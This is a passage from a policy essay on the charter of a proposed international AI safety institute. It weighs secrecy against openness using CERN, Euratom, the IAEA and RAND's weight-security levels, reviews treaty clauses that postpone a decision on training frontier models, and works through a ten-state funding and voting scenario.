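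If an AI institute copied the clause, its members would have to decide whether a model's weights are a "result". The weights could be considered the main result of a training run, in which case the institute must publish them. They could also be considered apparatus, like CERN's magnets, which CERN keeps while publishing its measurements. Both readings seem defensible, and adding an exception later could take an amendment, so there is good reason to settle the point at the start. The founders could require publication of "results, other than model weights and information that the Council considers dangerous to release".

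An institute's staff and buildings are harder to change than the text of its charter. An institute that had hired openly for ten years would employ people who could not get security clearance from any member state, and it would have to move them to other work or dismiss them. Its offices would be set up for visitors, and partners worldwide would hold copies of its data. A duty to publish also doesn't guarantee that everyone can take part. CERN has such a duty, but after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, its members let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire in November 2024.

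An institute that starts with classified work may find it hard to admit new participants later. British scientists had worked on the American atomic bomb during the war, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain. Full cooperation did not resume until 1958, after Britain had built its own bomb. An AI institute founded by close allies could start quickly by using their existing security agreements. But if it later wanted to include India or Kenya, or a leading researcher with a Chinese passport, its secrecy rules might prevent this for years. Its testing would probably suffer too, because outside researchers cannot find mistakes in a method they are not allowed to read.

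### Euratom's four grades

The founders of Euratom tried to combine the two approaches. The heads of France's atomic energy commission feared having to share the benefits of French advances with other countries, according to CVCE. The West German government feared that France would use military secrecy as an excuse to avoid the supervision and data exchange that its partners had to accept, according to another CVCE account. Members of an AI institute could quarrel over companies' secrets in the same way.

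In the *Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (1957), the six founding states made secrecy an exception to the rule of sharing information. Article 24 covers information from Euratom's own research whose disclosure could harm the defence interests of at least one member state. The Commission gives such information a provisional security grade and sends it to the member states, which must protect it at once. Each state has three months to ask for the same grade, a different one or none. The highest grade requested then applies, and only a unanimous Council can lower or remove it.

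One cautious member can therefore keep a result secret against the wishes of all the others. If an institute has ten members, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wanting to classify a given result, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. A government also loses little by classifying results too readily. Under Article 27, the state that asked for secrecy must compensate a patent applicant for any damage, but the treaty provides no similar payment to researchers who wanted to publish.

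The *Euratom Treaty* also deals with inventions from outside. If a government tells the Commission about a secret patent application, the other members must give it the same secrecy grade. The government that reported it may refuse to let it circulate, but only for defence reasons. An AI institute might need broader grounds for refusal, because a method that helps a lone criminal make a pathogen may be worth keeping secret even if it has no military value.

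The Euratom Council's *Regulation (Euratom) No 3* (1958) sets four grades, from "Eura-Restricted" to "Eura-Top Secret", and a procedure for vetting people. For Euratom's own staff, it works as follows:

1. Euratom's Security Bureau asks the person's state of nationality to do the screening, and supplies ten years of addresses and details of the family.
2. If the person has lived in another member state or has connections there, that state helps with the inquiry.
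3. The state of nationality gives an opinion. If it objects, the Bureau must refuse. If it does not, the Bureau can still refuse for a serious reason.
4. Once the Bureau authorises the person, every member state must recognise the decision.

This solves the problem of the 45 agreements and prevents a laboratory's host country from deciding alone who works there. But it also gives each government a veto over its own citizens, which it could use against a researcher whose politics it disliked. The regulation's screening procedure provides no appeal against an unfavourable opinion.

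The secrecy rules for buildings affect ordinary work. Rooms with top secret papers need guards, an alarm and a cabinet with a triple combination lock, and staff must change the combination at least every six months. Someone must be able to immediately list everyone who has consulted a secret document. These are minimum standards, and a member state can add its own.

France kept its weapons programme under national control, so the grades probably covered much less than they might have. The system has lasted, though. When the Commission proposed common information security rules for all EU bodies in 2022, it excluded Euratom's classified information (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2022)119*, 2022).

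### Nationals of rival states at the IAEA

The IAEA has to protect secrets while employing people whose governments distrust one another. Under its statute, it is to recruit staff "on as wide a geographical basis as possible", provided they are competent and honest. More than 900 people from 95 countries work on safeguards, according to *Meeting the challenge of nuclear verification* by Aparo, who was head of the department. Under Article VII, staff may not take instructions from any government or disclose confidential information, and member states promise not to try to influence them.

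The agency's 1968 safeguards rules, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), allow staff to receive a state's confidential information only if their safeguards duties require it. The Board can receive specific information only as far as the agency needs this to do its job. The agency needs a Board decision and the consent of every state directly concerned before it can publish more than a summary list of what is under safeguards.

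In its safeguards report for 2018, the IAEA (2019) described a secure computer system with a tool for managing access, classroom training on handling classified information, and mock phishing messages to test staff. The agency had also set up a working group on protecting information that inspectors carry in the field. The report was itself restricted, but it appeared on a public website, Arms Control Law, in May 2019.

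The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can grant a request to keep sensitive information at a fixed location, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) may examine it without it leaving the country. An IAEA representative needs the NRC's written authorisation for access to classified material, under a rule published by FindLaw (2025). An AI institute could similarly leave a company's model weights on the company's machines and send its evaluators there. This would work for testing, but not for an institute that trains its own model, because it has to store the weights itself.

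Iran's dealings with the agency show how these arrangements can fail. A state may refuse particular inspectors, and in September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several senior ones. The director general, Rafael Grossi, said this removed about a third of the most experienced inspectors assigned to Iran. Axios' *IAEA* (2023) reported that he conceded the safeguards agreement formally permitted it. In June 2025 Grossi accused Iran of having secretly obtained and studied confidential agency documents some years earlier. Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025) reported that the agency had "conclusive evidence" of this.

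Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* reports that an adviser to the speaker of Iran's parliament alleged that Grossi had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists. The claim comes from one side of a bitter dispute, but a joint AI institute should expect similar claims whenever a member suffers a leak, and it will need access records good enough to answer them.

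The IAEA has kept working for decades under these conditions, which is encouraging for a testing institute with a wide membership. It is weaker evidence for a developer, because anyone who copied a frontier model's weights would have the model. The IAEA mostly guards information about other people's plants, and someone who stole that information would still have to build a plant.

### What guarding a frontier model requires

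The usual way to describe this kind of protection comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation. The report defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. The last column below gives rough examples of what each level would mean for an institute's founders.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What founders would have to provide |
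|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Ordinary office security |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | A security team and basic checks on staff |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | Few people with access to weights, proper vetting, rules for contractors |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | A separate secure site, cleared staff, control over suppliers |
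| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations | A purpose-built site, years of planning, help from national security agencies |

The companies do not appear to be near the top of this scale. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new measures were not meant to stop states that targeted the company specifically. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts frontier companies at roughly level 3. It also describes an incident in April 2026, when an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Using a model is not the same as copying its weights, but an institute that vets its own staff but not its contractors could have a similar incident.

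Public institutes might have to aim higher than companies, since governments would find it hard to explain the theft of a model they had paid for. Level 5 takes a long time to reach. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first set of requirements for it in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in May 2026. According to a fuller summary of the standard, they began with requirements that an organisation must plan for years ahead, such as buildings, hardware purchases and staff skills. Two of the team lead a task force that wants American laboratories to be able to switch to level 5 within three to six months of deciding to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

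Founders who want to keep AI development possible could choose a site with room for a secure building and buy hardware from vetted suppliers, without deciding whether to train anything. Opponents might see an unused secure building as a sign that the institute plans to develop AI. But companies would be more willing to lend unreleased weights for testing to an institute that could protect them, so the building would be useful even if the institute never trained a model.

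Level 5 security is harder to arrange for a joint institute than for a national laboratory, because it is meant to withstand the world's most capable intelligence services, and some of those belong to states that might be members. An American company can ask its own government for help, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort of this kind. If one member's agencies secured a joint institute, they would learn a great deal about its systems, and the other members would have to trust them not to use that knowledge.

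An institute also has to protect more than its model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to the methods and know-how that make models better. These are in code, documents and people's heads, and a researcher can pass some of them on in a short conversation. An institute can keep its weights in one building, but its staff take what they know with them when they leave, and many will be on loan from national laboratories to which they will return. The Centre for Future Generations counts this as an advantage of its proposed European laboratory, because it wants scientists to take new techniques back to their home institutions. That benefits ordinary research, but an institute designed this way would also leak its most sensitive methods.

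### What institutes ask of staff and share with each other

Existing institutes follow their governments' hiring rules. In its job advertisements, the British institute has required basic checks for everyone, strongly preferred people who could pass a counter-terrorism check, and reserved higher clearance for particular roles. It has been able to consider foreign applicants for some posts. American federal agencies usually hire only citizens, and the EU's staff rules normally require the nationality of a member state. All of these rules would need changes to suit a joint institute.

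Sharing information between institutes raises the same issues on a smaller scale. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, asks whether a leak of each kind of information would help someone build or misuse more capable AI, and whether the information is commercially or otherwise sensitive. She sorts the answers into three groups.

| Share by default | Decide case by case | Do not share with the whole network for now |
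|---|---|---|
| Lessons on running an institute | Early research results | Test results from before a model's release, while it is still unreleased |
| Standards for tests and risk management | Detailed test methods | Access to unreleased models |
| Testing software | Test results after a model's release | Weights, private data sets and secret methods |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Forecasts of risks and capabilities | Detailed reports of cyber incidents at companies |

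Thurnherr accepts that trusted allies might still exchange items from the last column bilaterally. She mainly worries that companies could stop giving the two institutes access if their secrets were shared too widely. She also points out that research on making models safe often makes them more capable, so research isn't necessarily harmless because it is labelled "safety".

A joint institute would have this problem from the start, because all its members would expect to see its findings. If a company thought that an unreleased model's test results would go to fifteen governments, it might share them only with the British institute. Under Article 13 of the *Euratom Treaty*, the Commission may pass on information it received with restrictions only if it ensures that the recipients respect them. The same rule in the institute's charter would let it promise a company that results would stay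 with named evaluators, even if the council asked for them.

### An open wing and a closed wing

Founders who want both openness and secrecy could divide the institute into two wings under the same charter, council and director. One wing would publish its work and admit almost anyone, while the other would hold dangerous models that only people with security clearance could access. This might be the best arrangement for founders who disagree about developing AI, because the open wing could start at once while the closed one waited for a decision.

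The Centre for Future Generations has proposed a laboratory with two security tiers. After three months of preparation, the laboratory's leaders would place each research programme in the upper or lower tier. Lower-tier programmes could spread across universities and companies in many countries. Upper-tier programmes would almost always use in-house teams at a central site, with very little outside collaboration. Only full members would have votes and access to the upper tier, while partial members would pay less. The think tank wants secrecy to be the exception, and suggests that hiding information without a clear security reason could be grounds for ending a programme.

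It also predicts that the balance will shift as models become more dangerous. The laboratory might then need an overhaul, probably "under tremendous pressure", with security clearances for much of its staff. The lower tier could shrink considerably, and partial members might be able to take part in less of the institute than they expected when they joined.

Even full members would not be equal in practice. A state with few experts and no experience of vetting could vote on the closed wing's budget but might have nobody who could go inside and check how the wing spent it. Opponents of development would have particular reason to object, since a ban on training is worth little if they cannot check whether training is happening inside. The charter could let each full member send one cleared inspector, though some governments would not accept others' choices.

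The country that hosts the closed wing would have more influence than its vote gives it. It issues the visas, its police guard the site, and its own citizens are the easiest for it to clear. If the host's agencies did the vetting, most of the staff could end up being its nationals. Euratom's procedure avoids this by leaving the vetting to each person's own state, and the founders could add a rule that the host must admit anyone the institute has authorised. A host that broke this rule would be in breach of an agreement but would still have physical control of the site.

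Moving between the wings would be hard for staff, too. Under Euratom's regulation, a research document that draws on a secret document receives the same security grade. A researcher who spent two years in the closed wing and then returned to the open one might be unable to publish anything close to the earlier work. Article 194 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) also binds people to secrecy after they leave their jobs. Young scientists need publications, so many of the best would probably avoid the closed wing.

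This would be bad for safety research in particular, because the researchers with the most freedom to think about how models go wrong would be in the open wing, without the most capable models, which would be kept in the closed wing. Open-weight models would be enough for many of the open wing's questions. For the rest, the institute would have to give some of its open-wing researchers security clearance early and let them into the closed wing for single experiments, with someone checking what they could write about afterwards.

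## Clauses that postpone the decision, and the dispute over using them

Founders can put off the decision on development by leaving a closed wing empty while governments argue, or by writing the delay into the charter. Treaty drafters have long had ways to let states start work together while they still disagree about where that work should lead.

### Five devices and their defaults

| Device | How it works | If members cannot agree later |
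|---|---|---|
| Interim charter | Members start on temporary terms and promise to negotiate permanent ones | The temporary terms usually continue |
| Review conference | Members meet on a set date to reconsider the charter | Nothing changes |
| Trigger clause | An activity starts, or members must reconsider it, when a stated event or date arrives | The activity starts only if the trigger works without a vote |
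| Expiry date | A clause, or the whole charter, lapses on a set date | The clause or charter lapses |
| Locked clause | Members can change it only by a harder procedure than the rest of the charter | The clause stays |

Whether a ban continues or lapses by default can decide the outcome when members are divided. Suppose that ten members split evenly on training frontier models, and that every decision takes seven votes. Neither side has enough votes, so a ban that lasts until members lift it would continue, while one that lapses after five years unless members renew it would end. Even after the ban ended, the institute could train models only if its mandate clause covered the work.

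The Non-Proliferation Treaty's founders gave it a term of 25 years from 1970 and required a conference to decide what should follow, because several states without nuclear weapons did not want to renounce them for ever before seeing how the treaty worked. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. They also hold review conferences every five years, and those of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed text, which left the treaty unchanged.

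The ban on mining in Antarctica, which states adopted in the Madrid Protocol of 1991, is a good example of a locked clause. It exempts scientific research on minerals. Until 2048, the ban can be changed only if all the states with a vote on Antarctic affairs agree. After that, a large majority at a review conference can propose ending it, but the ban stays until binding rules on mining are in force. If a change adopted by the conference is not in force within three years, any state may give notice that it is leaving the protocol.

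### How common such clauses are

Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, has done the main research on how states build flexibility into treaties. She drew a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the United Nations' treaty collection. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) reports that states designed more than half of these agreements to end. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2016) puts the share at just over half for environmental agreements and more than 80 per cent for economic ones.

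In the same sample, 70 per cent of agreements let states withdraw and 19 per cent have escape clauses, which let a state suspend its duties in stated circumstances. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) reports that only 13 agreements, about 6 per cent, have no escape clause, no right of withdrawal and no end date. A charter that tried to settle the question of AI development for good, with none of these provisions, would be very unusual.

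Koremenos explains end dates mainly by uncertainty. When states cannot foresee who will gain from an agreement, they may refuse a permanent one but accept one that lasts a few years. In 1962 Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares of the world's coffee exports, while African producers expected to grow. All of them could accept quotas that would soon expire. They renegotiated several times, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 per cent in the first agreement to 30.8 per cent in the 1983 agreement. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, had already argued that end dates become more common as uncertainty rises.

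Uncertainty probably explains only part of how long states make an agreement last. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that existing laws and institutions also have a significant influence. A coffee quota is also easier to let lapse than a laboratory with a lease and several hundred staff, so her findings better support an end date on a particular permission or ban in an AI institute's charter than one on the institute itself.

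### Intelsat's temporary terms

Intelsat, which owned the first global network of communications satellites, began under an interim charter. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes the bargain behind it. The United States wanted a quick success in the space race. European governments could not yet build a rival system but expected to be in a stronger position within a few years, so in 1964 they accepted American control in return for a promise to renegotiate.

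The United States began with about 60 per cent of the votes, and new members could never reduce its share below half. It still needed allies for important decisions. Budgets, for example, required the support of other members holding at least 12.5 per cent of all the votes, or in some cases 8.5 per cent if the members had not agreed within sixty days. An American company, Comsat, managed the satellites.

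*Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) required the governing committee to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969 and to include "all shades of opinion" in its report. The United States then had three months to call a conference, and members were to aim to have a permanent agreement in force by 1 January 1970. But under Article XV, the interim terms would continue until the permanent ones replaced them, however long that took.

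The committee reported in December 1968 and the conference opened on time in February 1969. The members needed two more conferences, a preparatory committee and a working group to agree on a text, which they did in May 1971 after Japan and Australia proposed a compromise. The agreement took effect in February 1973, three years late. It capped the American vote at 40 per cent and took management away from Comsat, but only after a transition that lasted until 1979. By then Comsat had managed the system for about 15 years under a deal that everyone had called temporary.

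The Europeans got what the interim agreement had promised them, and the United States had the early control it wanted, including over the type of satellite. Intelsat is a good precedent for postponing a dispute over who controls a project, but a poor one for postponing the decision to build, since all the members agreed from the first day that it would launch satellites. An interim charter for AI testing would also have the opposite default. If the talks on permanent terms dragged on, the institute would keep testing, and those who wanted to train models would have to wait.

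One article of the 1964 agreement may be more useful to an AI institute than the timetable. The founders estimated that the satellites would cost $200 million. If total contributions would exceed $300 million, a special conference had to consider the matter before the committee could decide. No member had to pay towards costs above the original estimate, and others could take over the share of any member that declined, with votes adjusted to match. A spending trigger like this is harder to reinterpret than the word "frontier", though it would loosen as computing became cheaper, much as a compute ceiling does.

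### The crime of aggression, from 1998 to 2018

When states agreed in Rome in 1998 to create the International Criminal Court, they postponed a decision about its powers. They agreed that it should try genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. Many also wanted it to try leaders who start wars of aggression, but the states could not agree on how to define aggression, or on whether the UN Security Council should first have to find that it had taken place. They listed aggression as a fourth crime anyway, but barred the court from trying anyone for it until members had adopted a definition and conditions for prosecuting it. Another article required a review conference seven years after the statute entered into force.

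The conference met in Kampala in 2010 and adopted a definition by consensus. It also required thirty members to ratify the amendment, with a year's wait after the thirtieth, and two-thirds of all members to approve activation in a separate decision after 1 January 2017. The thirtieth ratification came in June 2016. In December 2017 the members agreed to activate the court's power from 17 July 2018, exactly twenty years after they had adopted the statute.

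Reluctant states won concessions at almost every step. At Kampala they exempted the nationals of states outside the court, unless the Security Council refers a case. In 2017 France and Britain, among others, insisted on exempting members that had not ratified the amendment. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the court could investigate war crimes there but not the decision to invade, because Russia is not a member and could veto a referral. In June 2025 Ukraine and the Council of Europe agreed to set up a separate tribunal for the crime of aggression. The court's members reviewed the exemptions the following month, could not agree to remove them, and decided to review them again in 2029.

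A safety institute's founders could likewise list training frontier models among its functions and suspend that function until the members agree on conditions. This would help supporters, because later negotiators would argue about the conditions rather than the principle. Opponents who accept such a clause have reason to ask for several separate steps, since the reluctant states at the court used each step to narrow the power. The court's process took twenty years, which is far too long for a decision about AI. Its members took the first twelve to adopt a definition, and founders could avoid much of that delay by defining at the start what counts as training a frontier model.

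### The Enterprise

The Enterprise, the planned mining company of the International Seabed Authority, has a power to build that nobody has yet used. In the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, governments declared the minerals of the deep seabed the common heritage of humankind and created the Authority to regulate mining there. Richer states would help finance the Enterprise's first mine, and private miners might have to sell it their technology. The United States and several other industrial countries refused to join on those terms.

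A second agreement, in 1994, removed these obligations and kept the Enterprise on paper. The Authority's secretariat would do the Enterprise's work for the time being, and its first mining would have to be in joint ventures. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Report on activities related to the Enterprise* (2026), the process of making it independent can start when somebody applies for a joint venture with it or when the Authority approves somebody else's plan for commercial mining. When an application arrives, the Authority's 36-member Council must consider whether the venture accords with "sound commercial principles", a phrase that neither treaty defines. If the Council is satisfied, it has to make the Enterprise independent.

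After 32 years, neither event has happened. In May 2026 the Enterprise consisted of an interim director general, whose post the Council created in 2023 (International Seabed Authority, 2023), and one research assistant. The director general described talks with a possible partner as "very encouraging" but said other candidates were hesitating because the Authority has no rules for commercial mining. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reported that the Council again failed to finish those rules in July. The lack of rules is therefore delaying both events.

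Meanwhile the Enterprise may lose some of the seabed the treaties set aside for it. Applicants who want to mine outside the convention have asked for areas that overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres of reserved seabed. The United States, which never joined the convention, has been considering applications under its own law since 2025. In July 2026 the Authority's members unanimously reaffirmed that it alone may regulate this mining, and they discussed asking an international court for an opinion, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). Their agreement does not bind non-members such as the United States.

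The founders made two drafting mistakes that are easy to avoid. They made the trigger depend on what outsiders do, and they gave the Enterprise almost nothing to prepare with. If an AI institute could train models only after a company proposed a partnership, it might wait just as long. A better trigger would be a date, or an event that members can confirm themselves, such as the main developers withdrawing access for testing. The September 2026 signatories proposed something similar, that an institution convene states once models cross capability thresholds, but someone would still have to certify that a model had crossed one.

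### Why keep development open

Supporters of a clause that postpones the decision argue first that amending a charter later can take too long. ECMWF's members all wanted their amendment but waited 61 months for it, and a single reluctant parliament could have delayed it further. The best reply is that willing states can sign a separate treaty instead, as the OEEC's members did when they replaced their organisation in 21 months. Parliaments that approved a body to test models can also reasonably expect to be asked again before it builds one. I think this reply is fair on the law, but a new body has to find its own staff, site and machines, which may take longer than the treaty.

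The second argument is that an institute that is never allowed to train anything will struggle to attract engineers who can train models, guard weights and notice when a run is going wrong. Such engineers take years to recruit. Opponents can point to the Enterprise, which has a mandate to mine but has attracted no miners. An institute keeps its skills by using them, and it can do so through small training runs, which many opponents of frontier development would accept. The staffing argument is therefore a good reason to permit small runs, but a weaker reason to keep an unused right to do large ones.

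The possibility of a crisis is a reason to leave the charter open only if the founders are also willing to fund preparations years in advance. Companies might cut off testers, or governments might discover a dangerous flaw in every model they rely on and want one whose training they had controlled from the start. An institute that first had to change its charter would be too late, but one with an open charter probably would be too, unless it had already built a secure site and obtained security clearances for its staff. Governments would more likely turn to a company that already had the people and the computers.

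### Why close it

Opponents of development argue that rivals may join only a body that cannot develop AI. China would hesitate to show its models to an institute that might use what it learned to train a competitor for the West, and the United States would have the same worry about helping China. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues instead that both countries believe the winner of the AI race will dominate, and that each would do best by jointly backing the world's best laboratory. On that view, rivals would join because the body develops AI. Nobody has tested either claim. The United States and China signed neither of the 2026 texts, even though those texts did not propose joint development, so a ban on development is unlikely to be enough to bring them in.

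The second argument, that a developer is a poor judge of its own models, has better historical support in the US Atomic Energy Commission than in the complaints about the IAEA's double role. From 1954 the commission had to promote and regulate nuclear power while also running its own reactors and weapons plants. In hearings that began in 1972, some of its own researchers doubted that the emergency cooling systems of commercial reactors would work as the commission's rules assumed, and critics accused it of playing down such doubts. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, giving regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and weapons to an agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy.

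Supporters of development can answer that, as the split shows, an institute could begin with both functions and separate them once it trained models. But the American split took twenty years and was made by a single legislature with power over the whole agency, while the members of a joint institute might need an amendment. The split was also incomplete. The new regulator had no authority over most of the government's own reactors and weapons plants, so the Department of Energy largely supervised itself, and contamination at several weapons sites became a scandal in the 1980s. In 1988 Congress created an outside safety board for those sites, but the board could only make recommendations. A charter that separates evaluators from developers should therefore also give the evaluators access to the institute's own models and the power to stop a training run.

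Opponents also expect mandates to drift. Hooghe, Lenz and Marks found that organisations with open-ended contracts tend to take on more tasks, and ESA's members reinterpreted "peaceful" when they wanted to. Supporters reply that drift often leads away from building. The IAEA became an inspector, the OEEC's nuclear agency stopped starting reactor projects, and the Enterprise has never mined. These examples may not reassure anyone who fears a public frontier model. A power to build does little harm if it is never used, but a single theft of model weights could be impossible to undo, so an opponent can think drift towards building unlikely and still want a ban.

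Most of these arguments rest on a disagreement about what would happen without a public laboratory. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* compares a project run by several governments with an American government project, regulated private companies and a global project led by the UN. People who expect companies to build the most capable models regardless may see a public laboratory as a useful check on them, while people who hope governments will slow the companies down will see it as another competitor that gives its own members a reason to keep developing AI.

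### Where published proposals stand

Published proposals put the line between testing and building in quite different places.

In *A Joint International AI Lab*, Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, propose a laboratory as a response to the risks of highly advanced AI, and compare it with a national "AGI Manhattan Project". They model its procedures on the Biosafety Level 4 laboratory, where scientists handle the most dangerous germs. The comparison suggests a useful way to draft a permission. A state licenses a university to do particular work with Ebola in a particular building, and an AI charter could be just as specific. An earlier proposal from the think tank, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, went further by allowing very high-risk AI only inside an international joint laboratory. That would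 make the laboratory a developer from the start and prohibit everyone else from doing the same work.

In *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (2022), Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford recommend a more modest body, a multilateral institute at an American university with its own laboratory for basic and applied research. Like-minded governments would fund it jointly and negotiate a founding agreement covering its research agenda and security. The proposal is for something smaller than CERN, so the institute would build AI but probably not frontier models. The paper also suggests that the US government could later turn the institute into a federally funded research centre. Such centres work for an American agency, so the other members would want a say before that change.

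In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, Frazier (2024) doubts that a CERN for AI would work, because CERN grew out of unusual historical conditions and because AI research, unlike particle physics, is spread across many places. He prefers a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which experts meet at fixed intervals to assess others' findings. It would need much less money. The UN created a broadly similar scientific panel on AI a year later. But Frazier also argues that risk research needs data, compute and independent experts on a scale that only an international body could gather. A panel that reviews other people's work would not give researchers data or compute. Chatham House suggests a role in between, with a CERN for AI that might negotiate access to companies' models so that researchers could compare them.

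Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would give oversight and development to separate institutions. An international agency, which could grow out of the network of safety institutes, would monitor national rules on frontier AI. The United States and its allies would train frontier models with companies through their own partnership, starting with a pilot project and increasing investment depending on its results. The separation avoids the Atomic Energy Commission's problem, and the pilot postpones the expensive decision until members have some experience. Belfield assumes, however, that capability will keep depending mainly on ever more compute, and accepts that large improvements in training methods would weaken his case. Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations suggests that this has partly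 happened.

Only Belfield's plan would let governments bar a testing body from developing AI and still build AI elsewhere. Opponents of any public frontier model would gain only a more independent evaluator from the plan.

### Whether a lock can hold members who may leave

A locked clause binds the institute, but its members are still sovereign states. If all of them want to remove the lock, they can replace the treaty, even if its terms are meant to be permanent. If only some do, they can leave, or stay and found a second body. Most treaties in Koremenos's sample allow withdrawal, and Intelsat's interim agreement required only three months' notice.

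Founders could try to close this gap by having members promise not to train frontier models together elsewhere. Intelsat's history suggests that such promises weaken. Its founders wanted a single global system, and the interim terms ruled out regional rivals. The permanent agreement kept the language of a single system but included a procedure for setting up separate ones. By the 1980s members were running competing regional systems such as Eutelsat and Arabsat. Ukraine's special tribunal differs because its founders wanted to do something the existing court could not, and nothing in the court's statute stopped them.

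A lock still makes it harder to go ahead. States that leave lose the institute's buildings, machines and name, and they may also owe money. Under the 1964 agreement, a departing Intelsat member owed whatever was already due, plus a sum for future costs under existing contracts. An AI charter could also require test records and confidential information from companies to stay with the institute, and bar members from using them for training, even after they leave. The companies would have reasons to help enforce that rule. It would be much harder to stop the engineers from resigning and joining the new project.

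Opponents of AI development can use a lock to keep one institute out of it, but a lock can only delay a group of determined states, perhaps by a few years. Supporters of development might lose less by accepting a lock than it seems, provided they have enough money and willing partners to start again.

### Ten states in year three

Suppose ten states set up an institute and each contributes $20 million a year, for an annual budget of $200 million. The institute owns 5,000 processors for testing. In January of its third year, seven members propose to train a frontier model using 10^26 operations. Two of the others are doubtful and the third is firmly opposed.

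The run would take about 579 days on the institute's own processors, so the seven want to rent 50,000 processors for 58 days. At $2.50 per processor-hour, that costs about $175 million. If earlier experiments cost another $265 million, and staff, data and security cost $160 million, the project costs $600 million. That is $60 million each if all ten pay, or about $86 million each if only the seven do. We also assume that it takes two years to build a secure site and get security clearance for the staff who need it.

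| | Open charter | Closed charter | Staged charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on training | Council may approve any work that promotes AI safety | Ban, which all ten parliaments must agree to lift | Suspended until members meet stated conditions |
| Vote | Passes, 7 to 3 | Fails if one member refuses | Passes, 7 to 3 |
| Who pays | All ten | The seven, in a new body | The seven |
| Machines | Rented by the institute | Rented by the new body | Rented by the institute, after an outside audit |
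| Clearances | Start after the vote | Start after the new treaty | Largely complete before the vote |
| Earliest secure start | January of year five | October of year six | September of year three |

Under the open charter, the seven supporters can approve the project at one meeting. The three others must then each find $60 million, three times their usual annual contribution, for a project they voted against. If they leave instead, the seven must also cover their share of the ordinary budget. Security is the larger problem, since the institute has hired openly and has nowhere secure to keep the model weights. The council can wait two years or start with weaker protection. If it has already signed a contract to rent processors, it will pay for them every day it waits, so it may well start before the security is ready.

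Under the closed charter, the opponent can block the proposal for as long as it refuses to agree. If it agrees in return for a concession and the parliaments then move at ECMWF's pace, the amendment takes effect in February of year eight. The seven will probably prefer a new treaty, which at the OECD's pace would be in force by October of year four. The site and the clearances would take two more years, until October of year six, though a member with a secure national laboratory could shorten this considerably by offering to host. The old institute would still have ten members and could evaluate the new body's model, but seven of its ten member governments would own that model.

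The staged charter requires a vote by seven members on a defined run, an outside audit of the site's security, and an evaluator who does not report to the director. Only members that vote for the run pay for it, and the approval lapses if training has not begun within two years. During the first two years, the founders spent $25 million a year on a secure building and clearances. The opponent has therefore paid $5 million towards a building it did not want used, but it owes nothing for the run, so it has less reason to leave. If the auditors find faults that take eight months to correct, secure work can start in September.

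That date depends on everything going well. If the audit, the evaluator's appointment, the funding and the chip licence each have an 80 per cent chance of being settled within the year, and none affects the others, there is only about a 41 per cent chance that all four will be. Members who dislike the project could lower that chance further by arguing over the choice of auditors, while those who favour it could choose lenient ones. The founders would therefore do best to name the auditors, or at least the body that appoints them, before anyone proposes a run.

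If one of the seven changed position, the proposal would fail in the council under both the open and the staged charter. The other six could still found their own body, paying $100 million each.
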